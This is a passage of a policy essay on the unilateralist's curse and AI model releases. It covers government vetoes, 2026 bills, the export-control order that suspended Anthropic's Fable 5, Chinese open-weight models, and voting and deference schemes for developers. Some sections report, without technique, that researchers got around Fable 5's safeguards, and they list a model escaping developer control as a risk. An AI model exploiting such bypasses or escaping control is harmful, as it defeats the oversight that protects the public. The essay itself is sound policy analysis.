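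Barnett applies a similar concern to AI and concludes that governments should restrict training. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can easily copy it, and other countries may be unable to confirm that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks it would be far easier never to train the model than to get rid of it later. The proposed rules would ban training that uses more than a set amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let countries check one another's compliance.

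These controls may also become harder to enforce. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 10,000 chips to train today and nothing else changes, a single chip would be enough to train an equivalent after a little over eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two years at the faster one. A release authority could do little by then, since people could train the model themselves.

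The vulnerable-world argument could justify strict control over AI, but it is not an application of the curse. The curse concerns honest mistakes by people who share a goal, while Bostrom also worried about people who want to cause destruction and countries that cannot cooperate. The argument depends on how easily people can build dangerous models. As long as training a leading model takes thousands of chips, governments can identify most of the developers whose releases matter, and a veto can work. If training became cheap, the argument for monitoring chips and training would be much stronger. None of Bostrom's four responses requires a single project to build all AI.

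### Proposals in autumn 2026

A government with a veto can either make developers wait for approval or let releases go ahead unless it stops them. The difference is large when a release is irreversible, because a government that acts too slowly cannot undo it. Suppose an authority can review only 60% of candidates in time, and the rest go ahead without review. In the example above, developers would then release 3.3 of the ten harmful models instead of 1.6. Making unreviewed models wait would not add any harmful releases, but it would delay 36 of the ninety good models.

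In June the Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework because it would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release but would not let CAISI block deployment. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would give the government a narrow power to block AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon,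 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

The draft thus puts the burden on the government, whereas the argument for a release authority puts it on the developer. The requirement of imminent harm is a poor fit for open weights, because attackers may need months to find a dangerous use for a model after they download it. The government may also have little time to act. Government evaluators published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released its weights. If an American developer followed the same timetable, the Commerce Department would have four days to prepare a case and persuade a judge.

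Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Hashim also objected that the draft set no standards for the independent evaluators who would check models. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft did require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

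Anthropic called the part of the draft that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. On 7 December, Amodei said that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He described the document as less than a formal bill.

By then Amodei had publicly asked for a broader power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI improving itself, and controls on the overall pace of progress. Government agencies or testers they license would have to examine frontier models. The government could then block not only commercial releases but also training and internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk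 to the public". It would have to follow a well-defined administrative process so that officials could not make arbitrary decisions in secret.

This proposal does not require imminent harm and includes no stated requirement that the government first win in court. It also does not specify whether a release must wait for approval. The phrase "commercial model releases" might not cover a developer that publishes weights for free, although in July Anthropic had called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable".

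In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supported a government veto while expecting "many huge problems" with it. Lifland thought disputed judgments were unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risks is so immature, but a veto still seemed better than trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own work. However, Lifland preferred to slow progress by limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, rather than by judging each model against safety requirements.

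The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. This is closer to what the argument for a release authority recommends than either Anthropic proposal is.

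The bill would also permanently ban anyone from building superintelligence, even if they never released it. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly, including AI that only matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. The curse could justify the approval requirement, but a permanent ban also depends on the claim that no such system could ever be worth building.

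Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and plan to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation Congress passed.

### Would a veto protect the biggest companies?

*Regulatory capture* happens when rules or regulators serve the companies they are supposed to control. David Sacks, a White House adviser, made this charge against Amodei's November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A large company can usually afford mandatory tests and evaluators more easily than a new one can.

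Critics who want stricter rules also accuse Anthropic of acting in its own interest. Hashim wrote that the October draft looked like a victory for the company's business interests over its safety concerns. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He did not think society should trust Amodei with so much power.

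Sacks's and Hashim's accusations could both be true, since a law could burden smaller rivals and still be too weak to stop Anthropic's own models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Agreement among competitors makes it less likely that the plan favours Anthropic alone, but all three sell hosted access and could gain from limits on open weights.

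A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, so the charge of regulatory capture does not refute the case for a veto. It matters more in deciding who holds the veto and what it covers. Existing companies gain most from licensing, because it can keep rivals from building competing models at all. A veto over dangerous irreversible releases would affect fewer companies, but most of its refusals would still go to developers that want to publish their weights.

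## What happens when that authority is wrong or cannot reach everyone?

A release authority that wrongly refuses a model denies it to everyone who would have used it, and one that covers only some developers leaves the rest free to publish. Both problems appeared within a week in June 2026. An American order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for nearly three weeks. Meanwhile, a Chinese company published the weights of a strong rival model, and American officials could not prevent it.

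### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic hosted both and kept the weights.

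At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main instruction, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and applied "until further notice". Breaking it could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, even though the order did not bar Americans from using them.

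Lutnick cited laws meant to keep civilian technology away from an adversary's military intelligence services, but did not say what danger he saw. Officials gave their reasons to reporters, mostly anonymously. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but Dario Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment. Officials objected to the company's conduct as well as to the model. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", and another, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump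 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the bypass as narrow and said the technique had revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop essentially all new frontier model releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and did not think this order met those criteria.

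Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed an approved list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows that four members of Congress were still complaining to Lutnick about the model's "continued unavailability" on 18 June, the date some web pages wrongly give for its return.

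### Was it a wrongful refusal?

A refusal is wrong if the release would have done more good than harm. Most of the technical evidence about Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The company tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had reported Fable 5 doing. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere, so the order prevented very little harm.

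Anthropic's first statement did not mention the demonstration code, which is a reason to want a second account, but officials did not publish one in June. The closest thing to one is Anthropic's report that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders took Anthropic's side in a letter three days after the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. They argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The signers were more independent than Anthropic, but at that point they probably knew little about the government's evidence.

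The withdrawal of the controls does not show that imposing them was a mistake. Officials may have realised that they had overreacted, or they may have obtained the stronger safeguards they wanted. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Even if the order was a mistake, one mistake is little evidence of how reliable an authority would be over many decisions. An authority as accurate as the deciders in the formal model would still wrongly refuse about one good AI model in six.

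The case is also a weak test of a veto over open weights. The main reason to refuse in doubtful cases is that nobody can undo a release, but Anthropic hosted Fable 5 and could have switched it off later. The refusal was reversible too. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it temporarily, for at least two weeks, which may have delayed repairs to some flaws.

### An order without a procedure

The case is better evidence of how an authority should not make decisions, because the Commerce Department used powers designed for other purposes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military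 intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Neither had previously supported a worldwide restriction on access to an AI model.

The department's own past advice supported the opposite view. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export if the software itself stayed where it was. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

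The four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, who had evaluated the model, and whether other models with similar abilities had faced the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem first, what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would make that decision. Anthropic needed answers to most of these questions to comply intelligently.

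According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified at a July hearing that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that no other department had formally reviewed it and that no such review was necessary. He did not think that more regulation necessarily meant more national security.

Without published reasons, outsiders could not tell a considered judgment from a biased one. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, notes speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports some evidence against this: OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the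 administration's request. But OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order three days after. The government could have addressed the suspicion by publishing the standard it applied to both companies.

Secrecy also deprives other developers of useful information. If an authority explains that a model failed a particular test, developers can run that test on their own models and improve their estimates of the risk. If they learn only that the authority refused to allow the release, they cannot tell whether it found a real danger or misread the evidence.

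### Developers outside the authority's reach

On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) opened GLM-5.2 to its subscribers. It chose to do so at 17:21, the same time of day that Anthropic had received Lutnick's letter. Eastmoney's *智谱开源新一代旗舰模型GLM-5.2，适配国产算力平台* (2026) suggests that this was a response to Anthropic's shutdown. Z.ai published the weights on 17 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and sell the model. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that his own model was fully open.

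The American order made the launch of GLM-5.2 more valuable, though it cannot have caused Z.ai to build the model, since training one takes longer than a day. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 48% on 15 June. The much lower price of Z.ai's service was another attraction. GLM-5.2 was a much weaker hacking tool than Mythos 5, but the American government had less power over it because anyone could soon run it in private, whereas Anthropic was monitoring Mythos 5.

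In the formal model, an authority prevents fewer wrongful releases when it does not cover everyone. Suppose five developers could each publish an AI model with a true value of −1. One authority decides for four of them, and the fifth decides alone. The authority and the fifth developer each judge as accurately as any other decider, and their errors are independent. There are then two deciders instead of five, so the chance of a wrongful release is 29.2%. Even if the authority refuses everything, the fifth developer still wrongly publishes 15.9% of the time. The table extends the example to more developers outside the authority's control.

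| Developers outside the gate | Authority judges each release | Authority refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 15.9% | 0% |
| 1 of 5 | 29.2% | 15.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 40.5% | 29.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 49.9% | 40.5% |

Covering only four developers still roughly halves the chance of a wrongful release, which would be 57.8% with no gate. The chance falls further, to 22.5%, if the authority considers only models that at least one of the four wants to publish, because at least one of them will want to do so only 49.9% of the time.

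Being stricter does not help an authority control a developer it doesn't cover. If it refuses everything, it blocks all the good releases from the four developers it covers, while the fifth continues to publish both good and harmful models. A better-run authority would reduce the risk nearly as much and block far fewer good releases. If a panel of five decided by majority, the chance of a wrongful release would be 18.5%, compared with 15.9% when the authority refuses everything.

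These figures assume that the fifth developer is no more optimistic than the others. If it had moved abroad because it saw the least danger in publishing, the chance of a wrongful release would return to 57.8%, even if the authority refused every request. The figures also assume that all five have equally dangerous models, which was not true in June 2026. The strongest models belonged to American companies, so an American authority could have prevented the most dangerous releases even without power over Z.ai.

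R Street Institute's *Model Panic* goes further, questioning whether control over a provider gives any control over a capability. After Anthropic limited access to the first Mythos model in April, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle achieved comparable results on the same software by running several older open models together. However, they searched code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching code that may contain none. Finding flaws is also only part of an attack. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it still could not take over a browser.

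### The curse between countries

If every country had its own release authority, every developer would be subject to one, but the curse would reappear among the authorities. A model published with one government's permission becomes available in every other country, so the most permissive authority would decide for the world, just as the most optimistic developer does now.

Suppose each national authority is as accurate as a single developer, and each country has a developer ready to publish a model with a true value of −1. The chance that at least one authority wrongly allows a release is then 29.2% with two countries and 57.8% with five, the same as for that many developers deciding for themselves. More accurate authorities would lower this risk. If each authority were a panel of five deciding by majority, the chance that at least one of five countries allows a harmful release would be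 14.6%.

China already has the power to act as such an authority. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That may be right, but a government can also fail to stop a release because nobody with authority examined the model.

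Webster lists several benefits that Beijing may see in open models. They spread the use of Chinese technology worldwide, attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and put pressure on American companies' prices. A shortage of advanced chips also makes it hard for Chinese developers to serve many users themselves. Washington would see some of these benefits as disadvantages because the two governments' interests conflict, not because either has made a mistake.

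Their interests overlap on some risks, though. In July Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and better measures against loss of control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. He thinks it entirely possible that cyber threats to Chinese interests will lead to restrictions. The curse applies here because attackers can use a published model against Chinese and American companies alike, so both governments would benefit from an accurate estimate of that danger.

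One remedy would be to require both governments' consent. In the two-country example, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 29.2% to 2.5%. But the share of good models released would also fall, from 97.5% to 70.8%, since either government could block them. A government might also use its veto to hold back the other country's companies. Sharing test results is a smaller step that can make each authority more accurate without giving either government a veto, but both may then make the same mistakes.

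Separate authorities may also become more lenient over time, because each can argue, as developers do, that somebody else would have allowed the release anyway. A refusal then seems to prevent little harm while costing the country's own companies business.

### Can export controls stop published weights?

Export controls work best before publication, when a government can require a company within its territory to get a licence before sending weights abroad. If the United States applied a rule like the June order to open weights, it would in effect forbid American developers to publish them, because foreigners could download them. Earlier policy deliberately avoided this. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered certain closed weights but excluded weights that developers had made public. The Trump administration then chose not to enforce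 it. A ban on publishing might also meet constitutional objections. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

An American licence requirement does not bind a Chinese company that trains its model in China, but the United States can restrict the chips the company needs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that these controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open models, partly by using its chips more efficiently. Chip controls can delay a dangerous foreign model, but they restrict harmless projects as well, and they do not let American officials choose which models a foreign developer publishes.

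Once the weights are public, export controls can do very little. Z.ai placed copies of GLM-5.2 on the American site Hugging Face and on the Chinese site ModelScope. Washington could order Hugging Face to remove its copy, but people could still download the ModelScope copy or share copies they already had. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For published weights, those would have to be resources that remain scarce, such as chips and large cloud services, because the files can be copied freely.

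In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* says that they wanted to retaliate for the alleged copying of American models through distillation. A domestic ban would mainly affect companies that obey the law, including those that use the models for defence, while criminals and foreign intelligence services would keep their copies. Sanctions against a developer, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised in Moonshot's case, might discourage its next release but could not withdraw models it had already released.

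Restrictions on American models can also strengthen developers outside their reach. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), the analyst Chorzempa warned that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers to develop. In June, foreign companies that had built their businesses on Fable 5 learned that they could lose the model overnight, a risk they would not have faced with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. If many customers switch for this reason, the American authority will control a smaller share of the models people use, and foreign developers will have more money to train new ones.

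### The costs of concentration

When one authority decides for every developer, its bias affects all their releases, not just one company's. Suppose the official in charge underrates every model by one standard deviation, perhaps because officials get blamed for disasters but not for blocking useful models. The official would refuse half of all models with a true value of +1, rather than 15.9%. An official with the opposite bias would approve half of all models with a true value of −1.

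Mistakes would also tend to come in groups. Suppose an authority wrongly approves 15.9% of harmful models on average, and ten harmful models reach it. If its errors are independent, it will usually let through one or two. But if all ten share a danger that its tests cannot detect, it may approve them all. The average number of mistakes could be the same in both cases, but a society that can cope with two harmful releases may not be able to cope with ten at once.

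When a single body controls releases, an outsider who wants to influence them needs to persuade only that body. The June case began with a report from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also builds its own models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Nothing in the public record shows that Amazon acted in bad faith, and it later joined Anthropic in drafting standards for such reports. But a single authority that acts quickly and in private gives companies an obvious way to damage their rivals.

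Refusals change who makes money even when everyone is honest. A refusal usually protects established companies, because a newcomer that cannot publish its weights has to compete by selling hosted access, which requires many more chips. The Fable 5 order instead hurt a leading company by removing its product for nearly three weeks, which benefited its competitors in America and China. Because some companies gain from a refusal whatever its effect on safety, the authority will always hear from people with a financial reason to exaggerate the danger, as well as from developers who want approval and have a reason to play it down.

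An authority that can refuse releases also has power over the companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public in June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw the "overhanging risk" that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at will as a threat to those plans. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he reserved the right to change its scope, and to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A company in that position has good reason to please officials on matters unrelated to safety. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no evidence that the government used the June order to reopen that dispute, but a less scrupulous authority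 could trade approval for such concessions without putting the deal in writing.

Such a power can affect companies that never receive an order. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they refused to cooperate. Anthropic's experience therefore made the arrangement less voluntary, although Congress had not changed the law.

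A national authority's decisions also affect people who cannot vote in its country. The June order cut off access to Fable 5 for users everywhere, and the European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory", as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to withdraw the best American models "arbitrarily and abruptly" had undermined its own plan to export them.

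### Rules that would limit the damage

Published criteria would address unexplained and unequal decisions. Developers could test their models against them in advance, and outsiders could check whether the authority treated similar models alike. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features that concern it and publish them in an existing category for newly controlled technologies.

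Anthropic has proposed criteria for one part of the problem, the severity of a jailbreak. Its draft, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily people can find out about it.

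By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first of these, since weaker models could do the same work. An official who disagreed would have to explain why. But companies should not make the final decision on rules that apply to them, because large developers could choose standards that they already meet and newcomers do not. Criteria also become outdated as new dangers appear, so the authority would need some power to act outside them, and it would have to give its reasons when it did.

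Appeals would reduce wrongful refusals, but the wrong kind of appeal would bring back the curse. If a lone official judges each model and a refused developer can ask a second, equally accurate official to judge it afresh, wrongful refusals of good models fall from 15.9% to 2.5%. But the share of harmful models approved rises from 15.9% to 29.2%, because each now has two chances. If a five-member panel hears the appeal instead and decides by majority, the official and panel together refuse only 0.5% of good models and approve 18.5% of harmful ones. The appeal body should therefore be more accurate than the first decider, or it could review only whether the authority followed its criteria and had evidence for its decision. That narrower review would correct bias and carelessness without giving every harmful model a second chance of approval.

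Time limits would prevent an authority from using delay as a punishment or a bargaining tool. Lutnick's order had no end date, and Anthropic did not know how long it would have to wait. For a hosted model, an emergency order could expire after two weeks unless the authority published its evidence and renewed it. If letting the order expire was a mistake, officials could issue another and the developer could switch the model off again. Automatic expiry would be dangerous for open weights, because a developer could publish them the moment the order ran out, and publication can't be reversed. If an authority misses a deadline on open weights, the decision should pass to the appeal body while the weights stay private.

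Requiring several votes inside the authority would reduce the effects of bias and capture. A lone official who underrates every model by one standard deviation refuses half of the good ones. If that official is one of five members deciding by majority vote, the panel refuses 6.8% of good models, compared with 3.1% if nobody is biased. Even if a rival company has bribed one member to refuse everything, the panel approves 88% of good models. This protection weakens if one minister appoints all five members.

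The voting rule must also cover refusals. Under American export law, the departments of State, Defense and Energy help review licence applications, but Kessler said BIS did not need their formal approval for a letter like the one to Anthropic. One department could therefore impose a restriction alone, while an application for an exception would go to several. If each of them could block the exception, any one department could keep a good model restricted, which is the reverse form of the curse. A majority vote on both imposing and lifting restrictions would avoid this. In an emergency, one official could still suspend a hosted model for a few days until the others had voted.

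## Can developers hold back by deferring to and consulting one another?

Developers can avoid some harmful releases without giving anyone power over them. Each can require a more favourable estimate of a release's effects before publishing, follow the group's judgment instead of its own, or compare evidence with the others before deciding. None of this requires a new law, and it can work across borders. Such restraint has lasted for months among a few people who dealt with one another regularly. It has failed when an outsider could easily do what the group had agreed not to do.

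### Raising one's own threshold

A developer that cannot consult the others can still learn from the fact that they have not published. Its decision to publish determines the outcome only if nobody else publishes. If the others have similar models and are judging independently, their restraint suggests that they see less value in a release. The developer should therefore revise its estimate of the release's value on the assumption that it is the most favourable of the group, and publish only if the revised estimate is still positive.

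Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this requires in a simple case. The true values of initiatives are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so are the deciders' errors. Everyone knows this, knows how many deciders there are, and uses the same threshold, T. The best threshold is the one at which a decider expects nothing from acting:

E(V* | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T) = 0

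For a lone decider, T is zero. It rises to 0.54 with two deciders and to 1 with four.

Suppose one of four deciders estimates the initiative's value at exactly 1. Based on that estimate alone, the expected value is only 0.5, because on average half of any estimate in this example is error. If any of the other three estimates were above 1, the initiative would go ahead anyway. This decider's choice therefore matters only if the other three estimates are all below 1, and in that case the expected value falls from 0.5 to zero.

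The table shows the effect of the thresholds on a harmful initiative (V* = −1) and a good one (V* = +1). The same method gives a threshold of about 1.13 for five deciders.

| Deciders | Threshold | Harmful goes ahead, no threshold | Harmful goes ahead, with threshold | Good goes ahead, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 57.8% | 8.0% | 94.9% |

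The method still helps if some deciders ignore it. If three of the four use a threshold of 1 and the fourth acts on any positive estimate, the harmful initiative goes ahead 21.5% of the time, less than half as often as when no one uses a threshold.

A careless rival is a reason for more caution. If one of two deciders acts on any positive estimate, the other's best threshold rises from 0.54 to 0.84. When the careless rival holds back, its estimate must be below zero, which is stronger evidence of harm than an estimate below 0.54. Developers often excuse a release by saying that somebody else would have published anyway. If that is true, little is lost by holding back, and if it is false, even the careless rival thought the release harmful.

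In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considered agents who share the same goals, are equally likely to see any given evidence, and cannot communicate. He proved that their best shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the expected result by changing strategy alone. Well-meaning developers would therefore have no reason to abandon the best common threshold.

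The equilibrium is weaker if the strategy involves chance. Suppose five developers each run a pass-or-fail test that is right 84.1% of the time, and that good and harmful releases, worth +1 and −1, are equally common. If each developer publishes after every pass, the average result is 0.21. The average rises to 0.30 if each publishes after a randomly chosen 46% of passes. If one developer then goes back to publishing after every pass, the average stays at 0.30, so concern for the common good gives that developer no reason to keep to the strategy. But if all five go back, the average falls to 0.21 again.

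Armstrong thought that identical agents could plausibly do better if they could take different roles. In this example, naming one developer to decide for all five does better, with an average of 0.34. The LessWrong essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly finds that voting works far better than separate adjustments by rational, altruistic agents. A majority vote would give 0.47 here. Voting adds less when each developer has a precise estimate instead of a pass-or-fail result. In the earlier example of deciders who act only above some margin, five of them averaged 0.43 without communicating.

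Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people could calculate the right threshold for acting. A person would need to know how many others face the same decision, know how reliable their judgments are, and express the value of an initiative as a single number. Developers can't do this precisely for a model release, but they can ask how many others have a similar model. When several rivals have held back, they can require more than a narrow balance of arguments in favour of release.

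### Deferring in action

Under a *deference norm*, an actor complies with the judgment of a group or institution even while disagreeing with it. A developer that follows one can still publicly argue for release, so the group hears the argument and may later accept it.

People with different moral theories could adopt a norm of deference. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, might regard the norm as a real moral principle. Others could treat it as a practical guide to serving the common good.

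The simplest norm is for developers to obey existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did. Many people already accept these institutions, so this norm is easier to spread than a new one. But the institutions may be biased, and because laws are national, each country can allow what the others forbid. If developers can communicate, they could instead vote and accept the result.

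Bostrom and colleagues also proposed a norm for people who cannot communicate. Each imagines a majority vote among everyone able to take the step, and acts only if the vote would favour it. If five deciders could predict one another's votes perfectly, a harmful initiative with a true value of −1 would go ahead 3.1% of the time, as in a real vote. If each assumed that the others agreed with them, the rate would be 57.8%, as if they had never imagined a vote. If each guessed that the group's middle estimate lay halfway between its real position and their own estimate, the rate would be about 20%. Even a poor guess about other people's views removes most of the danger, so long as the most optimistic decider realises that others are less optimistic.

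AI developers have plenty of evidence for guessing how others would vote, including public letters, safety policies and test results. But a company's actions can be a poor guide to its vote, because it may keep its weights private in order to sell access. A developer following the norm can also deceive itself about who the voters are. In July 2026, Moonshot could have imagined a vote among the 200 organisations that had just signed a letter in favour of open models, or among the few companies that had built a model as capable as Kimi K3. The letter concerned open weights in general, so even its signatories might have voted against publishing a particular model.

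### Sharing evidence first

Developers can reduce the errors that cause the curse by comparing their evidence before anyone acts. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same beliefs must have equal final estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. If developers' estimates were equal, none would be more optimistic than the rest.

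Real people start with different beliefs, and Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and a long discussion. Sharing evidence also takes time, and a developer may not know who else is facing the same choice.

Competitors can still share useful information. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how, in 2025, the two companies tested each other's models for blind spots. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated tests of abuse. Outside testers may catch mistakes that a company's own staff all make, and they can test a model without publishing it.

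Evidence is much harder to share when it is itself dangerous. In Bostrom and colleagues' example of airborne HIV, most of the researchers think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

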